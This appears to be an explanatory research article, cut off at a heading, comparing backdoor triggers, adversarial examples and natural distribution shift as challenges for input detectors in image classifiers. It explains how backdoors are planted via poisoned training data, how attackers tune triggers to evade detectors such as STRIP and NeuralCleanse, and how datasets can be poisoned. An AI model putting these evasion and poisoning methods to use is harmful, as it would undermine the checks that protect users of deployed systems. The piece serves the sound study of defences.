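# How backdoor triggers, adversarial examples and natural distribution shift differ as problems for input detectors

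## Backdoors, adversarial examples, natural shift and the detectors that screen inputs

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. An input detector is an additional procedure that runs while the trained classifier is in use. It accepts each input or flags it so that a person or a fallback system can handle it instead.

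Suppose a car's classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit. Someone involved in training may have deliberately taught the network to give that answer whenever a certain sticker is on the sign. This planted behaviour is a backdoor, the sticker is its trigger, and a photograph that contains the sticker is a triggered input. An attacker can also cause the mistake in an honestly trained network by studying it after training and computing a pattern that fools it. The altered image is an adversarial example. The mistake can also happen without an attacker if the sign is in fog or the manufacturer has changed the camera, so the pictures no longer resemble those in the training set. This is natural distribution shift.

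### A sticker planted in training

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the backdoored version of this stop sign. They imagined a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays an outsider to do it. The user tests the returned network on images kept back for the purpose and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer therefore has two goals: to match an honest network on ordinary images, and to control the answer on images with the trigger. Write $P(x)=1$ if image $x$ contains the trigger and $P(x)=0$ if not. The second goal is then

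$$\arg\max F_{adv}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F^{*}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x)=1,$$

where $F_{adv}$ is the poisoned model (the one with the backdoor), $F^{*}$ is the model that honest training would have produced, and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants.

To plant a backdoor, Gu and colleagues took a dataset of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the training images. They relabelled the stop signs among these copies as speed limits and trained a network for each trigger. The attack success rate, meaning the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was 90.3% for the yellow square, 94.2% for the bomb and 93.7% for the flower. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network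 trained without the altered images. A user who looked only at the average would probably have accepted all three models. A user who checked each class might have hesitated over the bomb model, whose accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the poisoned model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

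The yellow square does little harm by itself. In a variant of the attack meant to produce any wrong label, adding the square lowered the unpoisoned network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the poisoned network's accuracy on images with the square was 1.3%.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, give the general form. If the training set holds $|D^{b}|$ benign and $|D^{p}|$ poisoned samples, the poison rate is

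$$\alpha = \frac{|D^{p}|}{|D^{p}| + |D^{b}|}.$$

The training algorithm minimises the sum of the errors on clean and poisoned samples, with the same error measure for both, so the network learns to respond to the trigger as part of its training. The poisoned share of the data can be small. Gu and colleagues used about 10% in an experiment on handwritten digits, while a face-recognition attack that Guo and colleagues review exceeded a 90% success rate with roughly one poisoned sample in ten thousand. An attacker can also edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the data or, with full control of the training, design the trigger and the network's response together.

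### A pattern computed against the finished model

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) also attacked the recognition of stop signs, but without tampering with the classifiers' training. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign.

The usual definition of an adversarial example, here in the notation of Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, is

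$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

To make an adversarial example, an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input $x$ so that the classifier $f$ assigns a different label, keeping the size of the change (the norm $\|\delta\|_p$) within a budget $\epsilon$. *Adversarial*, a set of lecture notes by Wong (2022), describes this as a search for the permitted change that makes the model's error largest. Depending on the attack, the permitted change may be faint noise over the whole image, any pattern inside a small patch, or, for text, replacing words with synonyms.

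Faint noise is no use on a real road sign, because the camera may not register it. So Eykholt and colleagues made the change visible and shaped it like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. Leaving out a term for the colours a printer can reproduce, they looked for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^{*}\big).$$

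The mask $M$ confines the change to the sticker areas. The transformation $T_i$ shifts and turns the stickers to match the sign's position in photograph $x_i$, and the loss $J$ is small when the network outputs the target label $y^{*}$. Averaging over many photographs is meant to make one set of stickers work from many distances and angles. The network classified the stickered sign as Speed Limit 45 in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

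Those results are from attacks on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing attacks on commercial systems worked every time against certain functions but had a much lower success rate overall. One likely reason for the lower rate is that many commercial systems keep a record of where signs are.

Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples can both involve a sticker on a stop sign, and the two signs might be hard to tell apart by eye. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker facing a network trained without tampering has to use whatever pattern happens to make it misclassify, while one who controls the training can choose any trigger and may prefer something inconspicuous, like a Post-it.

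### Fog, new cameras and new signs

Natural shift also has a formula, though it describes a whole population of inputs instead of a single one. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ its correct label. Covariate shift, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it, means

$$P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X) \quad \text{while} \quad P^{tr}(Y \mid X) = P^{te}(Y \mid X),$$

with $tr$ for training and $te$ for testing or use. In words, the pictures change but the right answer for any given picture does not. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) tests sign detectors on scenes with graded levels of rain, snow, haze and shadow. The new-camera case is familiar to ecologists, who photograph wildlife with automatic cameras: according to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets for natural shift, classifiers trained on some cameras do poorly on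 new ones because the light, angle, background and mix of animals all differ.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories from around the world. ResNet50, a standard image network, classified 92.6% correctly on the ordinary test set and 87.7% on crops under 30 by 30 pixels, such as distant signs produce. They also retrained it for each test dataset, leaving out that dataset and, if it came from a single region, all images from that region. Accuracy on these held-out datasets averaged 89.0%, with a low of 84.6% on Polish signs. CLIP, a model that learns from images and text together, scored 95.3%, 93.1% and 93.5% on the same three measures. The test sets differ, so the gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of natural shift. But a loss of a few percentage points is much smaller than the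 near-total failure that an attacker can cause on a chosen sign with a backdoor or an adversarial example. Wong describes this as the difference between average-case and worst-case change.

Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class for which the classifier has no label, such as a bicycle when the training data had none. Covariate shift occurs when familiar objects appear under new conditions, such as at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reserves "semantic shift" for a changed relation between inputs and labels, but here the term means the arrival of new classes. Flagging the bicycle is the best outcome because the classifier has no correct label to give it. A stop sign in fog still has a correct label, which the network may well find, so a flag could be a nuisance.

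### Representations, confidence and the decision boundary

Many detectors look at what happens inside the network, so a little of its machinery is necessary. A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before and produces a new list

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ come from training and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The lists in between are the input's representation, also called its latent features. The last layer turns the final list into one probability per label. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is commonly taken as its confidence.

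Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) describe the result geometrically in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. The classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per label, and the decision boundary between two labels is the set of points where their scores tie for highest. An attacker who crafts an adversarial example pushes an input across an existing boundary. Poisoned training instead changes the regions, so that stop signs with the sticker fall inside the speed-limit region, perhaps far from its boundary.

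The simplest detector flags any input on which the classifier has low confidence. It would have missed the Post-it sign, which the classifier labelled with 95% confidence. It can also miss natural shift, because networks are often overconfident about classes they never saw in training, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### From a score to a decision

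A detector usually reduces what it measures to one score per input, $s(x)$, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A high out-of-distribution (OOD) score is supposed to mean that the input is unlike some set of reference data.

Take nine images. Five are benign, with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four are malicious, with scores 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5 the detector flags three of the four malicious images, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five benign ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

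| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true against false positive rates. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores above a randomly chosen benign one. The nine images make $4 \times 5 = 20$ pairs of one malicious and one benign image. The malicious image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for chance.

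A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still be useless. If one image in ten thousand is malicious, a false positive rate of 20% means about 2,000 false alarms for every malicious image. Here malicious inputs are the positive class, so a false positive is a false alarm. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positive class, so their false positives are anomalies that the detector missed.

### What exactly is the detector judging?

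"Backdoor detection" can mean three different tasks, which Guo and colleagues distinguish by whether the detector examines a model, a training set or a single input.

Checking a model for poisoning happens before the model is used and can take hours. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes one family of methods in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. These methods try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small pattern that reliably flips the model's labels. The result applies to the model as a whole and doesn't show which future images will carry the trigger.

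Poisoned samples in a training set can be found only by whoever trains the model, so a user who leaves training to an outsider, as in the stop-sign case, cannot look for them. The trainer can examine all the samples together with their labels, which nobody can do later. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit is suspicious, and a few hundred poisoned samples may form a visible cluster where a single one would not. NIST notes that such cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data.

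Flagging a triggered input in use is harder in both respects, because the detector gets a single unlabeled image and must decide before the car acts on the classifier's output. This task is the subject from here on. It is also the only one of the three tasks that arises in the same form for adversarial examples and natural shift, because neither changes the model or its training set.

Because of that shared form, researchers often treat the inputs alike, as anomalies. Yang and colleagues define an anomaly as a departure from some predefined normality and list defence against adversarial examples among the uses of anomaly detection. According to Miller and colleagues, anomaly detectors with no examples of an attack to learn from rely on attacked inputs being atypical compared with clean ones. Karunanayake and colleagues argue for a single defence against adversarial examples and OOD inputs,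 because it would use fewer resources, be simpler to maintain, and be able to exploit any patterns the two share.

Triggered inputs fit awkwardly into this scheme. Images with the yellow square appeared throughout the poisoned model's training, so whether a new one counts as unusual depends on which data it is compared with. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were fixed because, they argued, the purpose of neural networks is to recognise a property of an input and treat it specially. This raises the question of whether one detector that flags unusual inputs can handle planted triggers, computed perturbations and natural shifts such as fog.

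## What each attacker controls and who moves first

A detector that screens a stop sign with a sticker on it has only the image and the network to work with. It has no record of whether someone trained the network to respond to the sticker or computed the sticker for an existing network. That difference determines what the attacker could choose and what the attacker had to guess. The table gives the usual form of each case. Several entries have exceptions, including universal perturbations, which don't fit the last row.

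| | Backdoor | Adversarial example | Natural distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Training data, training code or weights, and usually the inputs in use as well | Inputs in use only | No attacker, so no access |
| Knowledge | Always the trigger; otherwise anything from a few training samples to the whole system | The finished model's weights, or only its answers to queries | None; the change does not depend on the model |
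| Timing | Before deployment, and again when sending a triggered input | After deployment | Any time after the collection of the training data |
| Commitment | Attacker fixes the trigger and the response before seeing the deployed detector | Attacker can study the detector, fail and try again | None |
| Reuse | One trigger works on many inputs | Usually a new computation for each input | One change can affect every input for months |

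### The NIST categories

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, sorts attacks on classifiers by the stage of learning and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. The objective doesn't distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, because both count as integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing rather than making it unusable or extracting private data.

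Adversarial examples and backdoors require different attacker capabilities. The taxonomy lists six: control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs in use, and the learning algorithm's source code; query access to the model; and "label limit", which is actually a restriction, because the attacker can alter training samples but not their labels. An attacker needs control of an input to use an adversarial example. An attacker who doesn't know the model's internals also needs queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods. An attacker who plants a backdoor through data needs control of the training data to plant it and control of the inputs in use to trigger it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires both. Control of the source code can replace control of the data, particularly if the user outsources the training. Direct changes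 to the parameters are classed separately, as model poisoning, even if they produce the same backdoor.

The taxonomy leaves out failures that occur without an adversary, such as fog on a stop sign, so it doesn't cover all three cases. *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018), comes closer by treating attacks as instances of distribution drift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Poisoning alters the training data, while an adversarial example alters the data the model meets in use. A backdoor attacker puts the same trigger first into the training set and later into an input, which removes much of the mismatch that a detector might have relied on.

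### From a few samples to the weights

Attackers with access to training vary widely in strength, and Papernot and colleagues rank them. The weakest can only read the training data, which is enough to build a substitute model and test attacks on it. Stronger attackers can inject new samples or modify existing ones, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm.

An attacker who only injects samples into the training data doesn't choose the training settings and can't inspect the finished model before its release. Public datasets are often lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If somebody else assigns the labels, the attack typically takes more poisoned samples.

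A low poison rate is less reassuring than one might hope. Papernot and colleagues review a theoretical result by Kearns and colleagues: for a learner to reach an error rate $\varepsilon$, the attacker must control no more than a fraction

$$\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

of a large training set. For 90% accuracy the limit is about 9%. But this is a statement about overall accuracy, which a backdoor attacker has every reason to leave alone. The face-recognition attack with one poisoned sample in ten thousand is far below the limit and still succeeds on triggered inputs.

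An outside trainer, like the one in the BadNets scenario, can do much more. The trainer can measure the attack success rate, adjust the poison rate and retrain, or add a penalty that makes poisoned and clean samples look alike in the network's representations. Vassilev and colleagues also list attacks on the network's architecture and on the random numbers used in training, which don't require tampering with the data.

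An attacker who adds a backdoor by editing the weights of an honestly trained network leaves no poisoned sample in the original training set for a defender to find, but the backdoor may not last. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server, most backdoors fade if the attacker's machines stop taking part regularly. They last longer in parameters that the model rarely uses.

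### One objective for three attacks

In spite of these differences, the attacks have a common mathematical form. In slightly different notation, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{x_\circ \in \mathcal{T}} \; \min_{x} \; \ell(x, t_{x_\circ}; \theta) \qquad \text{with } \|x - x_\circ\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } d(\theta, \theta_\circ) \le \delta.$$

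Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, $t_{x_\circ}$ is the label the attacker wants for input $x_\circ$, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives that label. The attacker may replace $x_\circ$ with a nearby input $x$ and the clean weights $\theta_\circ$ with poisoned weights $\theta$. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the altered input similar to the original, a property Pang and colleagues call fidelity. The limit $\delta$ applies to $d$, the average difference between the two models' predictions on other inputs. A small $\delta$ preserves specificity by keeping the poisoned model close to the clean one on those inputs.

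The familiar attacks are special cases:

- With $\delta = 0$ and a single target input, the weights cannot change, and the solution is an adversarial example.
- With $\epsilon = 0$, the input cannot change. This is a poisoning attack, which makes the model fail on chosen inputs that nobody has altered.
- If every target input receives the same change $x - x_\circ$ and the same target label $t$, the solution is a backdoor, with the shared change as its trigger.

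An attacker has to change the input, the model or both, since an unaltered model gives its normal output on an unaltered input. Pang and colleagues point out that the formula describes only the attacker's goal and assumes nothing about access. It therefore doesn't specify an order of moves. One attacker performs both minimisations and can adjust the input and the model in response to each other without waiting for a defender to act.

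One experiment tested the benefit of tuning an input and a model's weights together by alternating between adjusting the input with the weights fixed and retraining the weights with the input fixed. It used four image datasets: CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), a 20-class subset of ImageNet, ISIC (skin lesions with seven diagnoses) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The experiment assigned a random target label to each of 1,000 test images per dataset, then measured how much the attack had to change the input and damage other predictions to reach a given confidence.

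When an attack combined input changes with poisoning, a small amount of one substantially reduced the other. On GTSRB, with the confidence set at 90%, allowing 5% of the input change that a pure adversarial attack needs reduced the damage to other predictions by more than 48% compared with pure poisoning. On CIFAR10, allowing 10% of the damage from pure poisoning cut the necessary input change by 37%. The GTSRB reduction is small in absolute terms, about 0.13 percentage points, because pure poisoning lowered accuracy there by only 0.27 points. The ImageNet subset, where pure poisoning lowered accuracy by 3.83 points, leaves more room for a noticeable reduction.

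Pang and colleagues also give a geometric reason, for a simplified case with two classes. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the target input lies at distance $h$ from it. Poisoning alone has to push a dome of height $h$ out of the boundary to enclose the input, and every other input inside the dome changes label too. If the attacker first moves the input a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, a dome of height $(1-z)h$ is enough. The volume of a shallow dome in 50 dimensions is roughly proportional to the 25th power of its height, so moving the input by 5% of the distance removes about 73% of the unintended label changes. They prove that the fraction removed exceeds $z$ for every $z$ between 0 and 1, assuming a spherical dome and evenly spread data inside it.

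The two changes also reinforce each other. On the skin-lesion images, the adversarial attack with a fifth of the full input change reached a confidence of about 0.25 in the target label. Poisoning with a fifth of the full damage reached about 0.4, and the joint attack exceeded 0.8. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't quite fair, because the joint attacker has two kinds of access and each of the others has one. It is still the relevant comparison for backdoors, because a backdoor attacker normally has both.

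The trade-off also affects detection. As the input change on the ImageNet subset grew from zero to 0.35 of the full amount, the share of attacks caught by a detector that compares inputs with normal images rose from 17% to 53%. The share caught by a detector that looks for poisoning in the curvature of the model's loss around the input fell from 63% to 44%. An attacker can also choose a setting in between, and at one such setting on CIFAR10, three detectors caught 29%, 43% and 29% of attacks.

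Those tests used a separate target for each attack. For backdoors with a reusable trigger, Pang and colleagues started from TrojanNN, which chooses the trigger's pixels and then separately retrains the network. They alternated the two steps and added terms to the objective to evade two known defences. NeuralCleanse searches the model for small triggers, while STRIP, an input detector, blends each image with clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly varies. To evade STRIP, they trained the network so that predictions on blended triggered images would vary. On GTSRB, with a trigger 0.4 times as wide as the image, STRIP's F-1 score (a summary of how many triggered inputs it catches and how many of its flags are right) was more than 0.3 lower than against the original attack. NeuralCleanse's anomaly measure, which indicates a backdoor when it is above 2, fell by more than 2. A detector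 that combined the two methods improved on STRIP's F-1 score by less than 0.2.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker can choose the trigger and the model's response to it together, which is called co-design. The attack is also adaptive if the attacker knows which defences it has to pass.

### A model with two features

A very small model makes the difference in control easier to see. Let every clean input have two features, with $x_1 = +1$ for positives, $x_1 = -1$ for negatives, and $x_2 = 0$ always. The clean model's score is $x_1$, and it answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The attacker supplies a poisoned model with the score

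$$x_1 + 4x_2.$$

On clean inputs the extra term is zero, so the two models agree everywhere that the user is likely to test.

| Input | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Clean model's score | Poisoned model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | $(1, 0)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Clean negative | $(-1, 0)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Negative with the trigger | $(-1, 0.5)$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| Positive with the trigger | $(1, 0.5)$ | $+1$ | $+3$ |
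| Adversarial example made from a negative | $(0.1, 0)$ | $+0.1$ | $+0.1$ |

The trigger, $x_2 = 0.5$, gives a negative input a score of $-1 + 4 \times 0.5 = +1$, the same as that of a clean positive. A detector that uses only the score cannot distinguish the two, but one that checks $x_2$ would flag the triggered input, since $x_2$ is zero in every clean input. The attacker has no reason to put the trigger on a positive input, which would produce a score of $+3$ that no clean input has.

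An attacker can't change the clean model's output through $x_2$, because the model ignores it, so the attacker must raise $x_1$ by more than 1. Stopping just past the boundary, at $x_1 = 0.1$, leaves a suspiciously low score. Raising $x_1$ to $+1$ avoids the low score but makes the input a clean positive.

The backdoor attacker chose both the weight of 4 and the trigger size of 0.5, and any pair with a product of 2 would have given the same score. A weight of 40 would need a trigger of only 0.05. If $x_2$ is always zero on clean inputs, the larger weight changes none of their labels. But suppose $x_2$ has a little random noise on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise flips fewer than one clean label in a million when the weight is 4, but about 31% of clean labels when it is 40, and nobody would accept that model. This is the trade-off between fidelity and specificity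 that Pang and colleagues describe.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, add a reason why triggered inputs may lie far from the decision boundary. The attacker fixes the trigger in advance, and it has to work on every input, including the one farthest from the boundary. If the scores of negative inputs in the small model ranged from $-3$ to $-0.5$, a trigger of $x_2 = 0.8$ would move the lowest to $+0.2$, just across the boundary, and the highest to $+2.7$. An adversary who computes a separate change for each input can stop just past the boundary.

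Finally, suppose the sensor behind $x_2$ warms up and starts to read 0.5 instead of 0. The poisoned model now labels every negative as positive, even though nobody is attacking it at the time. A single input $(-1, 0.5)$ doesn't show whether a person or a faulty sensor produced it. A run of inputs would help, because the drift also moves the positives to $+3$, while an attacker can leave them unchanged. A model that was never poisoned could fail in the same way. If $x_2$ is zero throughout training, the data provide no information about its weight, and plain gradient descent leaves that weight at its initial value.

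### The order of moves

In the small model, the backdoor attacker gained a large advantage by moving first, choosing a direction absent from clean data and deciding in advance where triggered inputs would land. In a real network, moving first also let the attacker test the backdoor against STRIP and NeuralCleanse beforehand.

The attacker, however, has to commit to a backdoor before knowing which detector the user will install, how the user will set its threshold, or whether anyone will retrain the model. Vassilev and colleagues mention backdoors that survive retraining of a network's last few layers on clean data, but the attacker has to plan for that retraining in advance. Proofs about detection depend on who chooses what. In one formal game, for example, the trigger is drawn at random so that the attacker can't select it.

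A backdoor attack may also leave evidence. Poisoned samples can stay in an archive for years, and a method called poison forensics traces an attack discovered in use back to the training samples responsible. The model's weights can also contain traces, which trigger reconstruction relies on. Because the attack depends on one planted response, the attacker loses a lot if that response is discovered. A defender who learns that $x_2$ matters can block every future triggered input with a single rule, whereas an attacker who uses adversarial examples can compute a new one after a discovery.

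An attacker who uses adversarial examples moves last, after the detector is already running. With enough knowledge or queries, the attacker can search for a perturbation that evades the detector as well as fooling the classifier. Defences against this have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences with attacks adapted to each. They also cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a classifier that resists them.

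Real attackers may use less of this freedom than researchers do. Apruzzese and colleagues, in a case study included in the taxonomy, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. Laboratory studies have clearly shown that inference-time attackers can adapt, but much less is known about how often they need to.

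The order of moves is also somewhat flexible. A backdoor attacker fixes the model's response to the trigger in advance but may still be able to vary the trigger's strength later. In the small model, any $x_2$ above 0.25 turns a negative into a positive. If the user installs a detector that flags $x_2 > 0.4$, the attacker can send $x_2 = 0.3$ and accept a score of $+0.2$ instead of $+1$.

Many systems also keep learning after release. In the real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, including the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, the attackers made their samples after the first version was in use and relied on later updates to train the system on them. Attackers can poison detectors in the same way. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their detectors on recent data because sensor readings drift naturally.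 An attacker can imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor while that data is being collected, so that the retrained detector accepts the real attack later.

Committing early seems to hurt a backdoor attacker only if the defender withholds something, such as a detector chosen or tuned after the model arrives. If the defender uses a published detector at its default settings, the attacker can train against it.

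### Universal perturbations and input-specific triggers

The last row of the comparison, on reuse, looks like a clean way to tell a trigger from an adversarial perturbation. It isn't. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that fools an honestly trained classifier $\hat{k}$ on most images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

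In this formula, $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern $v$, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which it may fail. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a sample of images. Whenever an image with $v$ added still gets its original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and shrinks $v$ back to the permitted size if necessary.

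"Universal adversarial perturbations" computes one pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 training images. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 10, in images whose largest pixel value averages about 250. When added to 50,000 new images, the patterns changed the predicted label on 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on the network. The pattern for VGG-19 also fooled each of the other five networks on more than 53% of images. Retraining helped only somewhat. After five further passes over data that included perturbed images, a newly computed pattern still fooled the VGG-F network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

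Like a trigger, such a pattern is fixed, reusable and effective on images that the attacker has never seen. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, calls it a "ghost" backdoor for this reason. Besides offering the freedom of choice that Gu and colleagues noted, triggers usually succeed more often than these patterns, according to the review, especially if the attacker wants a particular label. The experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fit this account. Their patterns pushed most images towards a few dominant labels that the algorithm found by itself, so an attacker who needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign may not find that label among them.

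*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) distinguishes universal perturbations from backdoors by contamination, since a universal perturbation acts at inference time on a model that nobody has tampered with. This distinction fails when an attacker combines the two methods. *Silent Killer* (2023) reviews one such attack, TUAP, which computes a universal perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it as the trigger for poisoning the real one. In a related attack that left the training labels correct, the attackers had to amplify the pattern at inference time, from a maximum pixel change of 16/255 to 48/255, which made the triggered inputs easier to see than the poisoned samples.

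Models that nobody poisoned can also have weaknesses that resemble planted backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls these "natural backdoors", a loose use of the word, since nobody planted them. Natural backdoors are a broader class than universal perturbations, which have to be faint and need not lead to any particular label. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) finds them in models that process program code and traces them to features of the training data that happened to correlate with an output. In the two-feature model, this would be an unpoisoned training set in which $x_2$ was usually high for positives.

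Triggers can also vary with the input, which Jin and colleagues note as an exception to their comparison. The attacker designs a rule $g$ before or during training and later reuses it to send $x + g(x)$, so each image carries a different pattern, as with ordinary adversarial examples. A detector that looks for the same patch on many images would miss these triggers, and a reconstruction method that assumes a constant trigger might too. Vassilev and colleagues raise the same concern.

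A backdoor attacker doesn't always need to control the inputs a model receives in use, although the NIST taxonomy treats this as a requirement. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that a backdoor can respond to a feature that some unmodified inputs already have. The attacker then has to act only once, during training, and an ordinary photograph can set off the backdoor even if the person submitting it doesn't know the backdoor exists.

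## Three meanings of "in-distribution" for a poisoned model

Detectors that look for unusual inputs have trouble with an ordinary photograph that triggers a backdoor. Whether an input is unusual depends on what it is compared with, and for a poisoned model "in-distribution" can mean three things. An input can be typical of clean data, meaning images and labels before any tampering. It can be typical of the training mixture, the clean and poisoned samples that the model learned from. Or it can be typical of a class inside the model, with a representation close to those of the class's usual members. The ambiguity does less harm for an honestly trained model, because its clean data and training mixture are the same.

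The answers can disagree:

| Input | Typical of clean images? | Typical of the training mixture? | Does the poisoned model treat it as a class member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a stop sign |
| Stop sign with the yellow square | No | Yes | Usually, as a speed limit |
| Skateboard next to someone in jeans, with jeans as the trigger | Yes | Yes | Often, as the attacker's class |
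| Random noise with the trigger pasted on | No | No | Often, as the attacker's class |
| Stop sign in fog, if the training data had no fog | No | No | Depends on the model |

The last column is based on the model's confidence, which is only a rough guide to its representations. A model can give two inputs the same confident answer while representing them differently in its intermediate layers, where inputs with simple triggers often form their own cluster.

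### 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,500

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, write the training mixture as

$$P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma) P_0.$$

Each training sample (an image and its label) comes from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$, the poison rate, and otherwise from the clean distribution $P_0$.

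Take 50,000 images in ten equal classes. An attacker picks 500 images from nine of the classes, adds a trigger to each and relabels them as the tenth. The poison rate is only 1%, but all 500 images land in the same class. That class now has 5,500 members, and the poisoned images are $500/5{,}500$ of it, or about 9%. With $k$ equal classes the share is

$$\frac{k\gamma}{1+k\gamma},$$

which grows quickly with the number of classes. If the same 50,000 images were in 1,000 classes of 50, the 500 poisoned images would outnumber the clean members of the target class ten to one.

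The training algorithm has no information that these images are different. In the ten-class case, about one in eleven training images in the tenth class has the trigger, and every training image with the trigger is in the tenth class. The second proportion is 100% at any poison rate as long as no clean image contains the trigger, though a network may fail to learn the association from a handful of examples. If 50 clean images happened to contain the trigger too, five in each class, 505 of the 550 images with the trigger (92%) would have the attacker's label, and the model would still do well on its training data by predicting that label whenever the trigger appears.

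This distinction affects where a defender sets a detector's threshold. Suppose the defender sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of the training images in each class. The detector flags 275 of the 5,500 images in the tenth class. Even if all 275 are poisoned, it misses the other 225 of the 500 poisoned images, or 45%. If the defender keeps the same score but calibrates the threshold on the 5,000 clean images in that class, the detector flags 250 of those and could also flag all 500 poisoned images.

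Once the model is in use, the proportions in the training mixture no longer apply. Pichler and colleagues note that a triggered input comes from $P_b$ alone. The detector has to tell $P_b$ from $P_0$, usually without any confirmed samples from $P_b$.

### Clean reference data and a poisoned model

A detector fitted on trusted clean images, using a network the attacker never touched, measures whether an input resembles clean data. If the detector instead uses the poisoned model's confidence, it measures how confidently that model assigns the input to one of its classes. The stop sign with the Post-it note could fail the first test, but it passed the second because the poisoned model classified it with 95% confidence.

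Many detectors mix the two by taking clean images as the reference but comparing inputs in the poisoned model's own representations. This can make the clean data useless. In the two-feature model, a triggered negative scored the same as a clean positive, so a million more clean positives would not help a detector that compared scores. To benefit from trusted data, the defender also needs a measure that the attacker hasn't been able to influence.

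### A trigger as a feature

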